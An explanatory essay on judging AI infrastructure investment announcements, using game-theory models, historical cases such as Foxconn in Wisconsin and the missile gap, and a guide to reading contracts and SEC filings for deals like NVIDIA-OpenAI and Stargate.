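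Suppose a GPU costs $1.00 an hour to operate and another $1.50 an hour for the chip and building. A rival is thinking of entering a region where an established company has announced a large expansion. With the rival there, the rental price will be $3.00 an hour if the company doesn't expand and $2.00 if it does.

If the company has only announced the expansion, the rival should enter. The company would then have to spend $2.50 an hour to earn $2.00, so it will drop the plan, and the rival will earn $3.00. If the company has already built, it can't recover the $1.50 an hour it spent on building, so it will keep renting out GPUs at any price above $1.00. If the rival entered, it would have to spend $2.50 an hour to earn $2.00, so it should stay away.

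Capacity therefore deters rivals only to the extent that the company can't undo it. A grid connection and a building are hard to move, but a company can often resell its chips or ship them to another site, and a cancellable order commits it to very little. An announcement can still discourage a rival that takes it as evidence of signed contracts, as competitors in the paper industry sometimes have, even if the company is bluffing.

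Buying up scarce land and power is a more direct way to stop a rival than announcing plans. Once a company has bought all of a substation's capacity, a rival can't connect to it, even if the rival doubts the announcement. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* describes smaller companies as desperate because the largest ones could take all the land, generators and cooling equipment.

### When news of progress slows a rival and when it spurs one

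Announcements about research are harder to read, because the same news can make one rival give up and another work harder. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two companies that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. At every moment, each company chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort makes a breakthrough more likely but costs more. Kocourek later developed the model further with Kováč.

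The simplest version, in which both companies can see each other's progress, gives exact numbers. With the prize set to 1, the cost parameter set to 1 and no discounting of the future, Kocourek's equations give these levels of effort:

| A company that has made | Rival has made no breakthrough | Rival has made one |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.38 | 0.67 |

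A company still at the start cuts its effort by about 30% when its rival pulls ahead, while one that has already made its first breakthrough raises its effort by about 75% when its rival draws level.

When companies can't see each other's progress, one that has made a breakthrough has to guess what sort of rival it faces. Kocourek found that it announces the breakthrough at once only if the research is hard, because the rival is then likely to be behind for a long time. If the research is easy, it stays silent, since the rival will soon catch up and would then work harder. If the difficulty is somewhere in between, each company would like the other to reveal first. A company that learns of its rival's breakthrough never announces its own. These findings assume that announcements can be verified, like a video of a working prototype, so a boast with no evidence would not have the same effect.

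*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models safety warnings that prompt a rival to speed up. Ding notes that a lead encourages a rival to give chase if the rival can still close it, and discourages the rival otherwise. Ding also describes two related models. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. In the model by Shao and colleagues (2026), a milestone discourages the rival by showing that the leader is further ahead, but also encourages it by showing that the project is feasible. Companies disclose the milestone when the discouraging effect is stronger.

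Evidence from the drug industry fits this fairly well. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) found that companies invested less in a field after a strong rival disclosed that it had started an early trial, but more after a weak rival did. Companies also seem to disclose less when they fall behind. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a company 13% less likely to report its own trial results.

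In at least one clear case of pursuit in AI, OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of this. The rumors were evidence that the problem might be solvable and that OpenAI might soon lose the chance to solve it first.

A lab's silence is weak evidence that it is behind. Kim and Poggi (2025) found in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* that very large rewards for winning can discourage companies from disclosing interim breakthroughs, and AI developers think they are competing for an exceptionally large reward. A lab that announces its progress may consider its lead safe, or it may need money more than it fears rivals trying to catch up.

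### Racing each other or serving customers

Some analysts think that companies plan their spending largely in response to their rivals. Sequoia argues in one essay that if there were only one AI company in the world, it would take its time, even if it were certain that AI would be as transformational as the internet, because chips and designs keep changing. Sequoia attributes the hurry to competition, since Amazon has a reason to follow whenever Microsoft escalates, and even overbuilding can be rational for a company that can survive the losses. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and the same essay calls the spending effectively a subsidy for startups, so it has an interest in the big companies continuing to spend.

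Sources with less at stake reach similar conclusions. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) treats heavy investment as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by investing heavily no matter what the others do, though all would be better off if they all invested less. *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper by Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), models companies competing for a few dominant positions and estimates that they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times if demand is less elastic. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that in a large enough market companies race toward artificial general intelligence even when reaching it has negative expected value for them. How much companies know about each other also matters. Ding lists *The simple game theory of AI race* (2026) by Biais,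 Landier and Vives among the models that show how gaps in this knowledge affect risk-taking and restraint.

Demand could also explain why Amazon and Microsoft raise their spending in the same quarter. If customers want more computing than anyone can supply, both companies would spend more even if neither was reacting to the other. The BIS estimate is compatible with demand explaining much of the spending, because if companies spend 1.5 times the efficient amount, two-thirds of that spending would have been worthwhile without any race.

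The two explanations lead to different predictions. If customers are driving the spending, new buildings should fill quickly and rental prices should hold up. If companies are mostly reacting to each other, a company should spend more after a rival's announcement even if its own orders haven't changed, and more capacity should end up idle. Customer orders are only partly independent evidence, though. Takshashila describes money that circulates among a few companies and reappears as demand. Fortune reports that BIS economists are worried about the same arrangements, in which cloud companies own stakes in the AI labs they supply.

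Both explanations are probably partly right. If so, five hyperscalers that raise their guidance in the same week are not giving five independent estimates of demand, because some are responding to the others.

### Talking to competitors in public

Announcements can also help competitors hold back together. A manufacturer that publicly says its industry is building too much may hope its rivals will cut their plans too. AI companies have made similar statements about safety. In June 2026, for example, the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Anthropic Urges Global Pause in AI", according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

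Whether such talk can work depends on the companies' incentives. In Takshashila's prisoner's dilemma it can't, because each company would keep investing even if it believed the others would stop. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects that description. If each company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, a public statement could reassure them. It would still be weak evidence of the speaker's intentions, since a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to slow down.

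Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied how long two companies could keep an agreement to slow down when each takes time to notice that the other has broken it. If both agree to advance at half speed and cheating takes six months to detect, a cheater gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress, and keeps it even if its rival then races too. When the risk of disaster is low, holding back is never stable, and at intermediate levels of risk it is stable only if detection is fast enough. Both companies racing is always an equilibrium. A call for a pause does not speed up detection, so letting outsiders check training runs would probably do more to sustain an agreement.

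Statements like these can also create legal trouble. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders publicly supported slowing AI development in a way that amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

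US law generally requires evidence of an agreement, and similar statements by competitors are not enough by themselves. Executives who worried about the same danger, or wanted to influence the same officials, would say much the same things without any agreement. The best evidence of coordination would be a change in behavior that made no sense for a company acting alone, such as canceling a profitable training run because it expected rivals to do the same.

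### Bluff or sincere optimism

A company that announces a figure that is too high may be bluffing, or it may sincerely believe the figure. The press release may be identical in either case, but the decisions it doesn't publicize should differ. A company that believes its claim hires operators and orders electrical transformers for the announced date, while a bluffing company avoids spending that would be useful only if the claim were true and keeps the right to cancel wherever it can. Sincere optimism becomes a less likely explanation if executives sell their own shares while promising record growth, or if the company gives its lender a much lower forecast than it gives the press.

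Inconsistent figures don't prove a bluff, however. A lender may have asked for a cautious forecast and a journalist for the most ambitious one, and the company may believe both. People within a large company can also disagree about whether a project is realistic. For example, the chief executive may believe the company will build a gigawatt of capacity while the finance department doubts it.

Sometimes outsiders can't tell whether a developer believes its own announcement or is bluffing. Early in a project, an optimist and a bluffer may act the same way. They may still do so later if most of the money at risk is other people's. If a developer puts each campus into a separate company and borrows nearly all the cost from lenders who have no claim on the parent, it may build even when it privately doubts that customers will come.

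The company's motive may not matter much to someone who only wants to know how much capacity will exist in three years. It matters more to a rival deciding whether to build nearby. A company that was bluffing may drop its plans as soon as the rival breaks ground, but one that was sincerely optimistic may build anyway and leave both with half-empty buildings.

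## What earlier announcements turned out to be worth

AI data centers are too new to have a long record of how often companies finish what they announce, but economists have tracked what became of announcements in older industries. A few famous failures, such as Foxconn's factory in Wisconsin, are also useful because a careful reader could have noticed problems with some of them early.

### Paper mills that companies announced and abandoned

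A paper machine, like a data center, is expensive and takes years to build, and its output competes with everyone else's. *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (Christensen and Caves, 1997) examines which announced expansions companies later abandoned in eleven North American pulp and paper industries.

The clearest warning sign was a missing date. In the supplement to their paper, Christensen and Caves estimate that the odds of abandonment were about 30 times higher for projects with no date than for otherwise similar projects with one. If a dated project had a 10% chance of being abandoned (odds of 1 to 9), an undated one would have a 77% chance (odds of 30 to 9). But companies can easily add a date to a press release, so this clue would become less useful if they knew that investors relied on it.

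On average, each unexpected project that rivals announced in the following year also raised the odds of abandonment by about 25%, or by about 60% when the count covered only projects in the same region. But Christensen and Caves found that while surprise announcements led companies to drop their own plans in industries with many competitors, they made companies more likely to finish in industries that a few companies dominated. If AI computing works the same way, a wave of announcements could lead the hyperscalers to build while some smaller companies abandon their plans.

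Small companies announced more than their share of projects and abandoned more of them. They were more likely to build on an empty site, which is riskier than adding a machine to an existing mill, but they also abandoned more of their expansions at existing mills. Disappointing growth in demand after the announcement also made companies more likely to abandon projects.

A company's record was a poor guide. Christensen and Caves tried six ways of measuring whether a company had finished its earlier projects, and none had a statistically significant effect. They had no data on projects before 1977, so their measures of reputation were crude. Still, the result is a reason not to put too much weight on a developer's claim that it has always finished its projects.

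Paper companies still abandon large projects. In December 2021 the Swedish company Billerud announced a commitment of more than $1 billion to convert a mill in Escanaba, Michigan, to make cartonboard. It canceled the plan in May 2024. According to Packaging Dive, Billerud said that feasibility studies and discussions with suppliers had changed the project's expected returns. The company had announced its "commitment" before this work was finished.

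### Car production plans that were nearly right

American carmakers have a much better record. For decades they told a trade journal, *Ward's Automotive Reports*, how many cars they planned to build in each of the coming months, up to six months ahead. The plans bound nobody, and the companies could revise them until the month was over. Doyle and Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, compared the plans with actual production from 1965 to 1995. These are the monthly averages, in thousands of cars, for plans made one month ahead:

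| Company | Planned | Built | Shortfall | Lost to strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 338.6 | 326.7 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Ford | 157.5 | 155.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Chrysler | 88.6 | 87.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| American Motors | 18.7 | 18.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

General Motors' realization rate, the share of an announced quantity that had materialized by a stated date, was about 96%. Strikes could explain most of the shortfall at all four companies, to the extent that the plans hadn't allowed for them, so deliberate exaggeration could explain only a little of it.

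Competitors took the plans seriously and tended to raise their own production when a rival announced high output. They also built more than they had planned when a strike cut a rival's output, because the strike left more customers for everyone else. Doyle and Snyder conclude that the plans carried information about demand, since a high plan suggests that a company expects strong sales.

The carmakers had factories, workers and suppliers in place, and anyone could compare the plan with the result a few weeks later. A developer announcing a campus for 2030 has none of these advantages. Averages over 30 years can also hide large errors in individual months, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out.

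### When late software looks deliberate

Software companies have often announced products long before they were ready, a practice that gave rise to the word "vaporware". In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995 and found that 47% were more than three months late. They concluded that some companies had announced unrealistic dates on purpose, to discourage competitors from entering the market.

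Lateness alone doesn't show that a company was bluffing. In a 1995 survey of about 8,000 software projects, the Standish Group, a research firm, found that 84% missed their deadline, went over budget or lacked some planned features, and that companies canceled more than 30%. Many of these were internal projects with no competitor to scare off, so ordinary optimism could explain a lot of late software. A bluff is more plausible when a company announces an early date just as a competitor is deciding whether to enter the market, especially if the company's own engineers are working to a later date.

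Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed a product launch date and found that news of the delay reduced their market value by an average of 5.25%, or about $119 million. In *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001) found that share prices rose after announcements that came with evidence and were relatively hard to reverse, but did not react to ones that companies could easily take back.

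### The missile gap

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the most consequential bluff of this kind. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik two months later. In November 1959 Khrushchev said that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year, but he didn't say how far they could fly. He wanted concessions over Berlin, so his main audience was the American government and its allies.

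In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, warned of a "missile gap". But in September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think about four were operational. In October 1961, the American deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how much stronger the American forces were.

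The early estimates mostly described what Soviet industry could build if it tried, but it was easy to treat them as forecasts of what it would build. Some physical evidence also pointed against a large force. The first Soviet missile was enormous and needed a huge launch pad and a railway to supply it, and American U-2 spy planes had photographed long stretches of Soviet railway without finding a confirmed missile base outside the test range. But they had covered only part of the country, so this evidence was inconclusive, and the public couldn't see it. The US Air Force, which gave some of the highest estimates, also stood to get more missiles if people believed them.

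Taking the threat seriously was still reasonable. Suppose ignoring a real missile force would do nine times as much harm as preparing for an imaginary one. By the rule for bluffs given earlier, a government should then prepare unless more than nine in ten such threats are empty. Khrushchev's claims worked for several years, but they also encouraged the United States to build missiles faster, and by 1962 it was far ahead.

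### Internet traffic that "doubled every 100 days"

In the late 1990s, executives, officials and journalists often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three or four months. In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, estimated that traffic on the main American networks had been roughly doubling every year since 1997. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, so a company that planned for that rate would expect 256 times as much traffic after two years, when the real figure would be about four times.

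Companies had a lot to gain from the higher figure. In late 2000, James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He cited this as proof that demand for fiber-optic cable would exceed supply over the next few years. If he had been right, Level 3 could have expected very good profits.

Several of the claim's many apparent sources led back to the telephone company WorldCom. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, a telecommunications industry report traced the claim to a February 1997 WorldCom press release and an April 1998 report from the US Department of Commerce. The government report took its numbers from a software company's white paper, which relied partly on WorldCom data that ended in 1996. Traffic may have doubled every few months in 1995 and 1996, when the web was first spreading,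 so the claim was probably out of date before it became famous.

People had also lost track of whether traffic or capacity was doubling. In a 2010 message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko explained that executives at UUNet, WorldCom's internet business, had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network. Capacity can grow much faster than traffic. On the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, Odlyzko found that capacity grew by 165% a year between 1996 and 2001 while traffic grew by 88%. At those rates, capacity would grow about 100-fold in nearly five years and traffic only about 20-fold.

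Nobody needed private data to see that the claim couldn't be true. At the end of 1994, the main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month, according to public statistics. Odlyzko worked out what would have happened if traffic had doubled every three months from then until the end of 2000:

16⁶ ≈ 17 million

If the claim were true, traffic would have grown about 17-million-fold. Even with 500 million users, a generous estimate, that traffic would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second per user around the clock. Most people used modems that averaged about 5,000 bits per second while connected, usually for less than an hour a day. That comes to at most about 200 bits per second over a whole day, so the claim was thousands of times too high for a typical user.

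Odlyzko's own estimate was less certain than this calculation, because most internet companies kept their traffic figures secret. One consulting firm thought traffic was growing by 200% a year, and a joint study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey put growth close to 100%. All of these estimates are far below the 1,500% a year that doubling every three months would require.

The companies did build the networks. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reports that they spent billions of dollars on millions of miles of cable, an estimated 95% of which was unused. Many companies were going bankrupt before they could connect their customers. A reader who had checked only for construction would have judged the announcements reliable.

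That 95% figure exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench is expensive and adding spare cable is relatively cheap, so a sensible company lays more than it needs at first. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* describes critics who complained that the press was confusing several measures, including unused cable and average use of the network. Prices are better evidence of a glut. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in 2001 that the price of a ten-year contract for one type of line had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. Carriers replied that any glut was temporary and that demand was still rising. They were right about demand, but many had borrowed too much to wait for it to catch up with supply.

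### Foxconn in Wisconsin and TSMC in Arizona

In July 2017 the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced at the White House that it would build a $10 billion display factory in Wisconsin and employ up to 13,000 people. It wanted tax credits from the state and goodwill from a president who was threatening tariffs. Wisconsin's governor, who faced an election the following year, wanted the jobs. In April 2021 Foxconn and the state signed a much smaller contract:

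| | 2017 plan | 2021 contract | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $10 billion | $672 million | 7% |
| Jobs | 13,000 | 1,454 | 11% |
| Maximum state tax credits | $2.85 billion | $80 million | 3% |

The state had tied its credits to hiring and investment, which protected much of its money, but it also meant Foxconn risked little by promising too much. Local governments were more exposed because they had already spent heavily on land, roads and water pipes. Microsoft later bought much of the land for an AI data center.

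The Wisconsin plan had several warning signs. In 2013 Foxconn had announced a $30 million investment and 500 jobs in Pennsylvania, but it never built the factory. The Wisconsin factory was supposed to make very large television panels. The glass for these panels is so hard to transport that manufacturers usually want a glass factory next door, and no glassmaker had committed to building one. By the summer of 2018, Foxconn had switched to a smaller type of factory. In January 2019 Louis Woo, an assistant to Foxconn's chairman, told Reuters that the company couldn't compete by making televisions in the United States.

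Foxconn's groundbreaking ceremony in June 2018, which President Trump attended, was little help in judging the project.

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made a similar announcement in May 2020. It said it would spend $12 billion between 2021 and 2029 on a factory in Arizona, which would start production in 2024 and process 20,000 silicon wafers a month. This announcement also had political reasons, since the American government wanted more chips made at home. In July 2023 TSMC said that a shortage of skilled workers would delay production until 2025, but the factory started volume production in the last quarter of 2024, as first announced. By March 2025 TSMC had raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. Most of that was still only a plan, but the original $12 billion had greatly understated what TSMC would attempt.

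TSMC's plan was more believable from the start. The $12 billion was spread over nine years, or about $1.3 billion a year, compared with TSMC's capital spending of about $17 billion in 2020. The company already made the same kind of chip in Taiwan and had large American customers for it. Within seven months of the announcement, its board had approved $3.5 billion for an Arizona subsidiary and it had bought the land. Foxconn also bought land, and its subsidiary Sharp knew how to make displays, but Foxconn didn't have a convincing reason to make them in Wisconsin.

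### SoftBank's $50 billion and 50,000 jobs

In December 2016 Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, met President-elect Donald Trump in New York. Son promised to invest $50 billion in the United States and create 50,000 jobs there within four years. SoftBank had good reason to want a friendly administration, because it owned most of the phone company Sprint and American regulators had resisted its earlier attempt to merge Sprint with T-Mobile.

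SoftBank probably did invest heavily in American companies, including Uber and WeWork. But it had announced its Vision Fund, a technology fund with a target of up to $100 billion, in October 2016, before the election, so much of the promised investment might have happened whoever won. Readers could have seen this by comparing the pledge with SoftBank's announcements from two months earlier.

The jobs are much harder to trace. SoftBank mostly bought shares in companies, and when it bought them from earlier investors, the money went to those investors, as did most of the roughly $8 billion it spent on Uber in early 2018. It's also unclear how many of a company's new employees SoftBank could claim, or whether it should subtract the thousands of people WeWork later laid off. When Son returned in December 2024 to promise $100 billion and 100,000 jobs, news organizations still couldn't establish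 whether he had kept the first promise. A month later, SoftBank joined OpenAI and Oracle in announcing Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers.

### Which promises companies kept

The carmakers and TSMC were expanding established businesses with existing customers. Foxconn needed a new supply chain in a place where the product made little sense, and the fiber companies needed traffic to grow many times faster than it did. A project's size relative to the company's normal spending also seems more informative than the total. An investment of $12 billion was modest for TSMC, but it would be a reason for doubt at a company with little revenue and no signed customers.

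Specific claims were easier to check but not always more accurate. Foxconn's exact figures for jobs and investment, for example, turned out to be wrong. Figures helped when people could soon compare them with results, as they could with monthly car production. SoftBank's promise of 50,000 jobs had a deadline but no agreed way of counting the jobs.

These cases can't show how often large announcements fail, because people remember failures better. Suppose companies keep 80 of 100 promises and break 20. If journalists return to half of the broken promises but only one in 20 of the kept ones, they will cover 10 broken promises and 4 kept ones. Someone who read all 14 articles would think companies break 71% of their promises, when the real figure is 20%. Companies introduce the opposite bias when they list past successes in investor presentations. Avoiding both biases means starting with every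 project announced in a given year, including forgotten ones, and finding out what happened to each.

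## Reading the documents to see what binds the sender

A reader judging a new deal can't wait years to see whether the companies keep their promise. But the companies have often signed a document, and its terms determine what each would lose by backing out.

The first thing to look for is the primary document behind the news, which may be a press release, contract or regulatory filing. Sometimes another party has published more than the company in the headline. In August 2026 Nscale, a London neocloud, signed a contract worth about $45 billion with an unnamed customer. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* reported the contract as fact because Aker, a large shareholder in Nscale, had described it in a regulatory announcement. The customer's name came only from an anonymous source who spoke to Reuters. Two months later Anthropic described its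 obligations to Nscale in its prospectus, as Resvoll (2026) reported in *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale*.

The next thing to check is the wording of the commitment. "Intends to" describes a plan, and "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum. "Has agreed to" usually means that a contract exists, though it may have conditions. In August 2026, NVIDIA announced partnerships with six financial firms to "mobilize over $500 billion of third-party capital" for AI infrastructure "over time, subject to definitive agreements". The money would therefore come from other investors, there was no deadline, and the firms had yet to sign the final contracts.

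The last step is to check who can end the contract and what it would cost them. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could end it by paying for about three more months, or $3.75 billion. The data provider PitchBook (2026) estimates that moving the work elsewhere in an emergency would cost $3–5 billion. On these figures, ending the contract would cost Anthropic at most about $9 billion, a fifth of the $45 billion total. SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer, can end the contract on the same notice.

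### From press statement to payment

The documents behind announcements fall into a rough order of force:

| Document | What it usually commits the sender to | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Nothing | Some reputation |
| Letter of intent | Negotiating, and perhaps confidentiality | Usually little |
| Framework agreement | Prices and terms for later orders, often with no minimum quantity | Little until the buyer places an order |
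| Definitive contract | Stated quantities and dates, subject to conditions | Depends on the termination clause |
| Take-or-pay contract | Paying for a minimum amount, even if the buyer doesn't use it | Up to all of the remaining minimum payments |
| Money paid | Nothing further | Whatever the sender can't get back |

There are exceptions to this order. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is a definitive contract, but the 90-day exit makes it much weaker than most. A letter of intent is occasionally expensive to abandon. In 2013 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that a company that negotiated in bad faith could owe its partner the partner's expected profits from the deal, even though the two companies in the case had labeled their term sheet non-binding.

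A take-or-pay contract also protects the seller only to the extent that the buyer can pay. When the buyer is a subsidiary with few assets and no guarantee from its parent, the seller may collect very little if the subsidiary fails.

### Where commitments appear in company filings

Companies listed in the United States file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. The notes to the accounts in these reports are often more useful than the press release because they separate what a company has signed from what it hopes to do.

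Purchase obligations are amounts a company has agreed to pay for goods or services it hasn't received yet. They are stronger evidence of future spending than guidance, which a company can lower whenever it likes. But companies don't all define them the same way, and some include orders they can cancel or postpone.

Leases not yet commenced are rentals a company has signed that haven't started, usually because the landlord is still building. Under US accounting rules they stay off the balance sheet until the building is available, so they are easy to miss. At the end of November 2025 the cloud company Oracle had $248 billion of them, nearly all for data centers and computing capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years.

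Remaining performance obligations are a seller's contracted sales that it has not yet delivered. They generally exclude anything the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, so they are more reliable than "backlog" or "contract value", which companies can define as they please. Oracle's total reached $455 billion at the end of August 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years.

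Together, these entries show that Oracle was renting buildings for 15 years or more, partly to serve OpenAI, whose contract would last about five. The contract averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue in late 2026. The accounting entry records OpenAI's promise to pay but doesn't show whether it will have the money.

Other promises are harder to find. In *Anthropic's S-1*, Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, describes a deal in which a separate company would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment notes that such obligations could appear in Anthropic's accounts as leases, purchase commitments or contingencies, which are possible costs that depend on a future event. Someone who checked only how much Anthropic had borrowed would miss them.

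### The legal protection for wrong forecasts

In the US, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts. Investors generally can't win damages over such a statement if the company identified it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without those warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

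The safe harbor doesn't cover statements about the present. "We expect to have a gigawatt by 2028" is a forecast, while "we have signed a contract for a gigawatt" is a claim of fact. It also excludes audited accounts and initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, and it doesn't stop the SEC from taking action. A company about to go public therefore has a strong reason to be more careful in its prospectus than in its press releases.

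The warnings are weak evidence of trouble, because lawyers include them even when business is good. When NVIDIA warned in November 2025 that its deal with OpenAI might not happen, Wccftech pointed out that companies use this part of a filing to disclose risks, and that the warning didn't mean the deal had collapsed. A warning deserves more attention if it names a particular deal, as this one did, or if the company has just added it.

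### How totals grow

Even accurate announcements can add up to a misleading total. Suppose a cloud company, a chipmaker and an AI developer each announce their part in the same 1-gigawatt campus. Based on the Foxconn and NVIDIA costs given earlier, the cloud company would announce a $47 billion investment and the chipmaker would announce $40 billion of orders. The AI developer would say it will spend $65 billion over five years to rent the campus. The announcements add up to $152 billion, but the campus costs $47 billion. That cost already includes the chips, and the cloud company earns it back through the rent.

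OpenAI's figures overlap in the same way. In the fall of 2025 it announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom. It was also planning 10 gigawatts of data centers under the name Stargate. These add up to 36 gigawatts, but many of the chips would presumably go into the Stargate data centers.

Sums that cover several years look large beside annual ones, so it is a mistake to compare all $300 billion of Oracle's contract with one year of any company's capex or revenue. Totals can also include spending that a company is free to avoid. For example, InterCapital's count of about $145 billion in "disclosed compute commitments" for Anthropic includes the full $45 billion for SpaceX.

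Revenue has a similar problem. In September 2026 many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) had reached $70 billion. The following month Axios reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the $70 billion included the full value of sales made through partners. If a partner sells $100 of access to a model and passes $60 on to the developer, the developer's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $60. Accountants can accept either, depending on which company controls the service before the customer gets it. Anthropic counts such sales in full, so comparing its revenue with OpenAI's $50 billion makes OpenAI look smaller than it would if both were counted the same way. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

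### NVIDIA's $100 billion for OpenAI

On September 22, 2025, NVIDIA and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems, and NVIDIA intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems came online. The companies expected to settle the details within weeks. Journalists often dropped the qualifications. Even Newsio (2025), in an article about how little the companies had settled, wrote that NVIDIA "would invest $100 billion".

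That article covered NVIDIA's November quarterly filing, in which the company warned that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" with OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed to investors in December that the two companies still hadn't completed a definitive agreement. According to iTiger's *NVIDIA CFO Clarifies $500 Billion Chip Orders Exclude OpenAI Deal*, she also said NVIDIA had left the deal out of its $500 billion total for chip orders. NVIDIA was therefore more cautious about the deal than many people who wrote about it.

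At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had broken down after some people inside NVIDIA raised concerns (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says*, 2026). Huang told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that NVIDIA would invest "one step at a time" (Fortune, 2026). He was right that the letter of intent did not commit NVIDIA to the investment. But he had stood next to Altman and presented the deal as historic, and shares in AI infrastructure companies had risen on the news.

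NVIDIA bought a $30 billion stake in OpenAI in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). That is 30% of the maximum in the letter. The chip sales fared better than the investment. When OpenAI announced the funding round, it said it would use 5 gigawatts of capacity on Vera Rubin systems, and in June Tech Times described OpenAI as an early customer for those systems. The January reports did not mean the partnership had ended.

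NVIDIA has also supported data centers by promising to pay if someone else can't. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, reported in August that NVIDIA had reduced one such promise, a backstop for OpenAI, from $250 billion to less than $120 billion. In its filing for the quarter that ended in July, NVIDIA disclosed a guaranty for the 4.25-gigawatt Portsmouth campus in Piketon, Ohio. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* reports that NVIDIA's liability across this and related guaranties can't exceed $105 billion.

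The two figures may describe the same promise, so adding them together could count it twice. NVIDIA has not spent either amount. Under a residual value guaranty, it would pay only if the assets were worth less than an agreed amount. If the guaranties do support OpenAI, NVIDIA could lose more than the original $100 billion, counting its shares, but most of that loss would depend on the data centers losing their value.

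### Stargate after the White House

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. They described it as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI developer, wrote that the companies didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the first site, in Abilene, where work was already under way.

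Neither answer settled the matter. Crews had started work at Abilene in 2024, so the site was real but predated the pledge. There was never a single $500 billion fund. Much of the money for buildings has come from lenders to the companies that develop each site. The developers of Abilene had raised $15 billion by May 2025, and that fall banks were arranging $38 billion of loans for two more sites, in Texas and Wisconsin. These sums total about 11% of $500 billion, but they leave out other sites and most of the chips, which Oracle pays for separately.

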